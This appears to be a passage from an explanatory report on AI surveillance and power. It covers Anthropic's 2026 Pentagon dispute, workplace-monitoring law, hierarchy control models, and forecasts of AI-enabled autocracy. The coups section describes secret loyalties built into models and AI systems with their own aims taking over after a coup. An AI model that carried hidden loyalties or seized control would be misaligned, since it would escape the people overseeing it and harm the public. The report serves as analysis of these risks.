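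The two sides could both oppose mass surveillance while defining it differently. The Pentagon does not count the analysis of purchased data as mass domestic surveillance, but Amodei gave such data as an example of the danger, saying AI could assemble scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows every lawful use also allows this analysis, unless a court or Congress prohibits it.

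At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

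In May the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use AI on its classified networks. The deals allow "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but how much the ban rules out depends on how that term is defined, which is disputed.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to exclude it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law in question covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that the government had no good evidence Anthropic would do so. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security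 days before he called it a risk. On March 4, the day after the formal designation was signed, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in this case is broader. The majority read it as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, so Anthropic's motive didn't matter.

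Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military was using it. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a deployed model, or see what the Pentagon asked it. The appeals court responded that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use an old version forever. That concern about future models is reasonable, but the Pentagon can test each version before using it.

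The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's public comments on AI safety were protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may criticize the government, but that the Pentagon must be able to count on a critical supplier. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deliberate subversion. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

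The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed several pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

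### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

A supplier has power over a government only if its refusal would leave the government worse off. Suppose the best AI model is worth 100 to an agency for some surveillance task, a rival's model is worth 95, and an open-weight model is worth 80. If only the best supplier refuses, the agency loses 5. If every company refuses, the agency loses 20 but keeps the other 80 by using the open-weight model. Anthropic faced this limit with the consultant in Mali, whose surveillance system kept running on local models after the company closed his account.

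Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic he had "many other vendors" to choose from. The May deals proved him right about the number of suppliers, and the June memorandum explicitly allows agencies to adapt open-source AI. But he also said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. A supplier with a clear technical lead can impose a larger loss while that lead lasts.

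Anthropic's restriction would also have been hard to enforce. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or an official investigation. The contract therefore relied mainly on officials keeping their word.

Anthropic told the appeals court that its refusal could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other suppliers will have noticed, and an executive who privately shares Anthropic's concerns now has a good reason to sign.

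Anthropic's refusal brought the definition of mass surveillance into public debate, which a quiet agreement would not have done. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If skilled staff at several companies refused to build surveillance tools, they would be harder for the government to replace than a single supplier, though an agency that already had a good enough model might not need them.

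Critics on both sides can agree that a company is the wrong body to set this limit. Trump and Hegseth objected to technology executives dictating terms to the military. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argued in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Americans' privacy should not depend on closed-door talks between the military and an AI company, and that Congress should act. A law on what agencies may buy and analyze would apply whichever model they used, including one they ran themselves.

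### Rules for employers

Employment law also developed when a supervisor could watch only a few people at a time. The European Union has gone further than most in updating it. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover software that reads only text, so a manager could still ask an AI model which employees sound angry in their emails.

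The AI Act also classes as high-risk many systems that assign tasks, evaluate workers or help decide whom to dismiss. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027.

The EU's Platform Work Directive should give delivery and ride-hailing workers stronger protection sooner. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It bars platforms from analyzing workers' private conversations, collecting data while they are off duty, or using personal data to predict whether they will join a union. A person, not software, must make any decision to close a worker's account. These rules protect self-employed workers, whereas the American law on union organizing excludes contractors.

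In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred employers from relying on software alone to fire people. He objected that its notice requirements would burden even businesses that used harmless tools. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 947, on automated decisions about workers, and AB 1883, on workplace surveillance tools. In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election that employers would have to consult and negotiate with staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology, and its government has since consulted on the issue.

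Employers are right that having managers review flagged cases is expensive. Suppose software reads the messages of 10,000 employees for $8,400 a year and flags 500 people a month. If a manager paid $30 an hour must spend half an hour on each case, the reviews cost $90,000 a year, more than ten times as much as the monitoring. But that expense is part of what protects workers because, like a warrant requirement, it gives the employer a reason to look only at cases that matter.

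Employers also argue that some monitoring keeps people safe. Truck drivers who fall asleep endanger others, and the mining company that tracked its workers' brainwaves reported far fewer accidents caused by fatigue. Banning such tools outright could lead to more deaths. But a camera installed to detect tiredness also records whom a driver talks to, so a safety exception protects workers only if it limits what the employer does with the recordings.

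Elected representatives can negotiate limits of this kind for each tool. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by staff, before introducing technology to monitor behavior or performance. But Belloc and colleagues found that the European workplaces they studied with elected representatives monitored performance more than those without, so representation does not necessarily mean less monitoring.

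Requiring agreement from workers' representatives helps workers more than requiring a notice, because representatives can ask for something in return. In the earlier example from Acemoglu and Newman, better monitoring let a firm cut each worker's wage by 10. A worker who is only notified about the software can accept the cut or quit, but a works council that can block the software could demand that the firm keep wages unchanged or use the data only for training.

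## Whether AI frees rulers and owners from needing other people's cooperation

A works council can bargain over monitoring software because the firm needs its members' work. Rulers also depend on other people. An order to clear protesters from a square has no effect unless officers pass it on and police carry it out, and any of them can delay, misunderstand or refuse. AI could reduce this dependence by helping leaders watch the people who carry out their orders, or by doing those people's jobs. Several writers have warned that this could concentrate power among very few people, perhaps permanently.

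### How orders weaken on the way down

Leaders of large organizations lose some authority at every level below them. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what the superior wants, so after *k* hand-offs, *a*^*k* of the leader's intent survives. If each of five layers carries out 90 percent of what the layer above wants, 59 percent of the leader's intent survives, compared with 95 percent if each layer carries out 99 percent.

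| Share carried out at each hand-off | After 3 hand-offs | After 5 hand-offs | After 8 hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

Even loyal subordinates lose part of a message when they pass it on. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Williamson drew on Bartlett's work and added that more is lost when subordinates have different aims from their leader (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*).

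Monitoring can reduce both the number of hand-offs and the loss at each one. If each manager supervises ten people, an organization with a million workers needs six hand-offs. If 90 percent of the leader's intent survives each hand-off, 53 percent survives all six. If software lets each manager supervise 100 people just as well, three hand-offs are enough and 73 percent survives. That rises to 97 percent if the software also raises compliance at each hand-off to 99 percent.

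Williamson wanted to explain why firms don't grow forever. If each manager oversees ten people and compliance is 90 percent at each hand-off, another layer multiplies the number of workers by ten but useful work by only nine. Suppose workers' output would be worth twice their wages if every order got through intact. Ignoring managers' pay, their output would be worth less than their wages from the seventh hand-off onward. At 99 percent compliance, that would not happen until the 69th. Better control therefore makes much larger firms and ministries workable.

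Economists disagree about whether loss of control limits a firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz showed in a 1978 model that it doesn't if employees can't tell when someone is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that result and cite a mathematical refutation published in 1981. The dispute would matter less in practice if software could watch everyone all the time.

Leaders seem to have had more trouble controlling how people work than what they deliver. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, which used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, found that control based on results passed through three levels with little loss, while control over behavior showed almost no consistency between levels. A police chief could demand more arrests, for example, but sergeants decided how officers treated people. Software that analyzes messages and body-camera footage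 could let the chief supervise officers' behavior directly.

In the model, every departure from the leader's wishes is a loss, but a subordinate who quietly ignores a foolish or cruel order may save the leader from a mistake or save someone's life.

### Watching the people who enforce orders

A small model that scanned police officers' messages could flag those who take bribes, complain about orders or talk unusually often with commanders of other units. Coup plotters have to talk to one another beforehand to find out who would join them, and each conversation is another chance for the software to detect them.

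False alarms make this less useful. If 20 of 100,000 officers are plotting, software with the error rates used earlier would flag nearly all of them, along with about 500 loyal officers. A ruler who arrested everyone it flagged would weaken his own force and give officers who expected to be arrested next a reason to move against him.

Monitoring also relies on someone to punish the people it catches. If 20 of 1,000 soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, the others can arrest them, but if 600 refuse, the ruler may know all their names and still be unable to punish them. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Better monitoring would not have given the plotters soldiers willing to attack.

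AI monitoring might have helped rulers earlier, before refusals spread. Soldiers are more willing to refuse orders when they expect others to refuse too, so a ruler who removes the first few doubters may keep hundreds of others obedient.

### Replacing them

A monitored soldier can still refuse an order, but a ruler with a machine that does the same job no longer needs the soldier's consent. Machines also shorten the chain of command, since a leader's instructions pass through one hand-off instead of six if they go straight to a million machines.

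Even partial replacement weakens the bargaining position of the people who remain, as it does for workers whose records train an AI. If machines could provide most of a ruler's security, he would depend less on the police, and they would have less power to demand better pensions or fewer orders to beat protesters.

So far AI has taken over desk work more than the use of force, as in the surveillance operations that Anthropic exposed in 2026. A ruler who wanted to do without police officers would need many machines that could search homes and control crowds.

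### A dictatorship that outlives its founder

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that surveillance would make a dictatorship permanent. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he examines totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and live. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were most secure while millions were starving. Later leaders softened the system because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. They could also see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

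In George Orwell's *1984*, televisions watch their viewers. Caplan thinks such a device would help a government root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". In his view, the main danger to the system is a skeptic inside the ruling party who hides his doubts until he reaches the top. He suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might one day screen out such people, and that longer lifespans could postpone the problem of succession.

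AI that reads decades of a candidate's private messages could do part of what Caplan expected of brain scans, though a careful skeptic would write nothing revealing. Caplan did not consider AI replacing officials. A ruler might leave AI systems to enforce his wishes after his death, which would make his successor's opinions matter less, but only if the successor couldn't change the systems.

Caplan also estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He admits that his figures, shown in the table, involve a lot of guesswork.

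| Condition | Caplan's judgment |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents are free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The estimate depends mainly on whether countries unite. If the risk is never above 25 percent, an overall figure of 5 percent implies at least a one in five chance that the number of countries falls. Caplan thinks a world government, if one formed, would begin democratically. He considers it very unlikely that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Someone who thinks this is more likely than he does should probably put the overall risk above 5 percent.

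### Taking power with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, stage a coup. Past plotters needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could build an army of AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would keep serving that person after the army adopted it. A few people, such as the leaders of an AI company, could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

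The report recommends that developers let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, share access to powerful systems among several institutions, and build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups. These measures would partly reproduce the protection people provide by refusing illegal orders.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to hand him power after seizing it, and could not easily use people to keep the AI under control at the same time. An attempted coup could therefore make it easier for AI systems with aims of their own to take over. This risk gives a cautious person a reason not to try, but it might not stop someone desperate or overconfident.

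In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could read billions of conversations, detect disloyalty and help a government suppress it before it spread. He adds that today's autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people often refuse to be as cruel as a ruler wants. Autonomous weapons would remove that limit. Amodei also expects AI to make propaganda more persuasive and give rulers better strategic advice.

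Amodei is most concerned about the Chinese government, but he also names democracies and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, as possible abusers. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his recommendation warrants some caution. However, other writers with less to gain have made the same argument about soldiers.

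### When a government no longer needs its people

Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need people's work. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, competition pushes companies to replace them. Those companies use their growing wealth to push governments and public opinion toward more replacement. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. It could also use AI to influence culture and behavior, which might make it harder for people to organize.

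Citizens would lose power if their government came to depend less on their work for revenue. For example, if a government raises 80% of its revenue from people's work, a general strike could cost it that 80%. If AI companies later provide 90% of its revenue, the same strike would cost it at most 10%.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and called the problem the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then replace people higher up. They propose spreading AI's benefits widely, so that people remain economically valuable, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose that value.

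The comparison with oil also suggests that a democracy can survive when its government depends less on its citizens' work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Retired people in many democracies pay little tax on work but still have a lot of political influence because they vote. But votes matter only while officials and soldiers accept election results. If AI replaced the officials and soldiers too, citizens would lose that protection along with their economic value.

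### Which steps depend on monitoring

The forecasts rely on cheap monitoring to very different degrees.

| Forecast | Step that depends on cheap monitoring | Step that depends on AI replacing people |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan: lasting totalitarianism | Finding skeptics before they reach the top | None |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar: coups | Finding and suppressing resistance | Seizing power without soldiers and officials who might refuse |
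| Amodei: AI-enabled autocracy | Detecting disloyalty before it spreads | Using weapons that need no soldiers |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | Helping the state steer behavior, which makes organizing harder | Producing growth and tax revenue without people |
| Drago and Laine: the intelligence curse | Little | Removing the incentive to invest in people |

Three of the five forecasts depend mainly on AI replacing people. Cheap monitoring can make a ruler's agents more obedient, but the ruler still needs them. Evidence that AI reads messages cheaply therefore does little to support a forecast that rulers will be able to do without soldiers or workers. That forecast needs evidence about robots, weapons and automated companies.

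Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step also needs its own defense. They point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to overrule it, the option to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Permanent rule by a small group requires at least four things: AI makes most enforcers dispensable, the group can control the AI, no rival stops the group, and its control lasts. If each had an 80 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the total risk could be higher because there is more than one way to take power.

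### Rivals at the top

A ruler who monitors everyone needs someone to run the system, and that person becomes dangerous. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, was one of the most powerful men in the Soviet Union when Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues feared him enough to arrest him that June. Generals, ministers and company owners would have a similar reason to unite against anyone about to gain sole control of an AI army.

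AI could let a ruler do without a secret police chief like Stalin's Lavrentiy Beria, but the ruler would still depend on engineers who could change the AI system. An owner who has replaced every worker still relies on the state to protect his property, and a government with its own automated army might decide to take it.

Dividing control among several organizations helps only if they check one another. Sania and colleagues found that systems split among many companies and agencies can also support authoritarian practices, because no one is clearly accountable. The security and military institutions that direct centralized systems often escape formal oversight. An army, a court and a legislature with separate powers and their own access to AI would be a better safeguard than several contractors working for the same ministry.

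### Sabotage and error

Machines that share a design can all fail together. If each of 100,000 soldiers has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing an order, the ruler loses about 1,000 of them. If 100,000 identical machines have a 1 percent chance of a shared fault, he usually loses none and occasionally loses all of them. The average loss is the same, but losing every machine at once could end his rule. An engineer or a foreign intelligence service could also cause such a fault deliberately.

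The ruler could reduce this risk by using several models, although different models often make the same mistakes. He could also keep some human soldiers in reserve, but then he would still need their loyalty.

Errors don't necessarily protect the public. Ball (2026) argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the technology for pervasive surveillance already exists, so its use now depends only on policy and budgets. The National Security Agency had collected far more than it could analyze, and after Edward Snowden's revelations it struggled to name successes beyond a case involving a single $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabab. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights survive for now thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence".

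Ball's claim is too strong if it means that money and political will are enough for reliable control, because software still misjudges people and officers still have to make arrests. But an inaccurate system can frighten people into obedience, and it can help police break up a protest even if they also arrest bystanders.

### Suppliers, rival countries and open-weight models

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI becomes more dependent on the companies that supply his AI, chips and electricity. The people who could refuse to cooperate are then a much smaller number of engineers and executives instead of millions of soldiers. A single supplier's refusal achieves little if others are willing to step in, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. The makers of the most advanced chips are harder to replace, but a ruler who has stockpiled chips can withstand a cutoff for some time.

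Open-weight models further reduce a ruler's dependence on other people, but they also help his opponents find flaws in his systems and protect their messages. Opponents may have the same model but still lack his data, prisons and weapons. A coup could be over in days, so plotters with exclusive access to a better model might win even if everyone else caught up a few months later. That head start would matter much less in a struggle lasting decades.

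In Caplan's account, free countries weaken dictatorships by showing their elites a better way to live, and a dictatorship that closes its borders learns less from the rest of the world and eventually falls behind. But military and economic competition between countries can also push every government to replace people with AI, even one that would prefer to move slowly. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter an AI-enabled takeover, because a government that used surveillance and propaganda to take over another country might never do anything obvious enough to justify a nuclear response.

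Scenarios of gradual replacement also assume that AI keeps improving while human institutions weaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as a common assumption of these scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. That assumption needs defending, because AI companies rely on chip factories, power grids and international trade, all of which could suffer if governments stopped working well. AI progress might then slow before people lost their influence. But a government could also neglect its citizens while protecting its data centers, much as some oil states protect their wells.

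Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They give no date by which a reversal would become impossible, so it is hard to say what evidence in the next few years would count against their forecast.

### Watching everyone to prevent a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, argued in 2019 that humanity might need very intensive surveillance to survive. He imagined someone discovering an easy way to destroy a city with materials anyone can buy. Harsh penalties would deter most people, but perhaps one person in a million would use the method anyway. To prevent the attacks, the police would have to notice each of these people while they were still preparing.

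Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Although this plan relies almost entirely on cheap monitoring, people would still make the final decisions and most of the arrests.

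Bostrom calculated that at around $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. For today's 8.3 billion people, that is about $1.2 trillion a year. Reading everything they say with a small model would cost about $7 billion, if someone had already recorded and transcribed it. Video is more expensive. At Dwarkesh Patel's rate of $300 a year, one camera would cost more than twice Bostrom's $140, and each tag would have several cameras.

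Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are 8,300 worldwide. Software with the error rates used earlier would miss 83 of them and flag about 41 million innocent people, or 5,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. Reaching that ratio would require a false positive rate of about one in 10,000, and the 83 missed attackers could each still destroy a city. Software that detects someone assembling a weapon might be much more accurate than software that predicts who will want one, but it would still have to catch almost everyone.

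Every country would also have to take part, because an attacker could prepare in any country that refused. Bostrom therefore thinks the worst cases would require strong global governance as well as surveillance. He doubts that countries would agree to it in time, because the United States and the Soviet Union lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still removed only part of the danger.

Bostrom argued that the possibility of a very dangerous invention adds a reason to develop these powers, which people should weigh against the reasons not to. He did not say that governments should build such a system. He acknowledged that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone show that there was a better way to live.

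In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the idea, one participant argued that excellent vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could also stop a biological attack. These defenses would work without anyone watching the public, even against attackers the police had missed. But they would not protect against an easily made nuclear bomb, so the case for surveillance is strongest for weapons that have no good defense.

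Caplan considers a world government the greater threat. He estimates the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall and 25 percent if only one remains. To be worth the risk, a world government would have to cut the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by about 25 percentage points. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than today's system does. Caplan replied that such a government could later become totalitarian, with no free country left to show its leaders an alternative.
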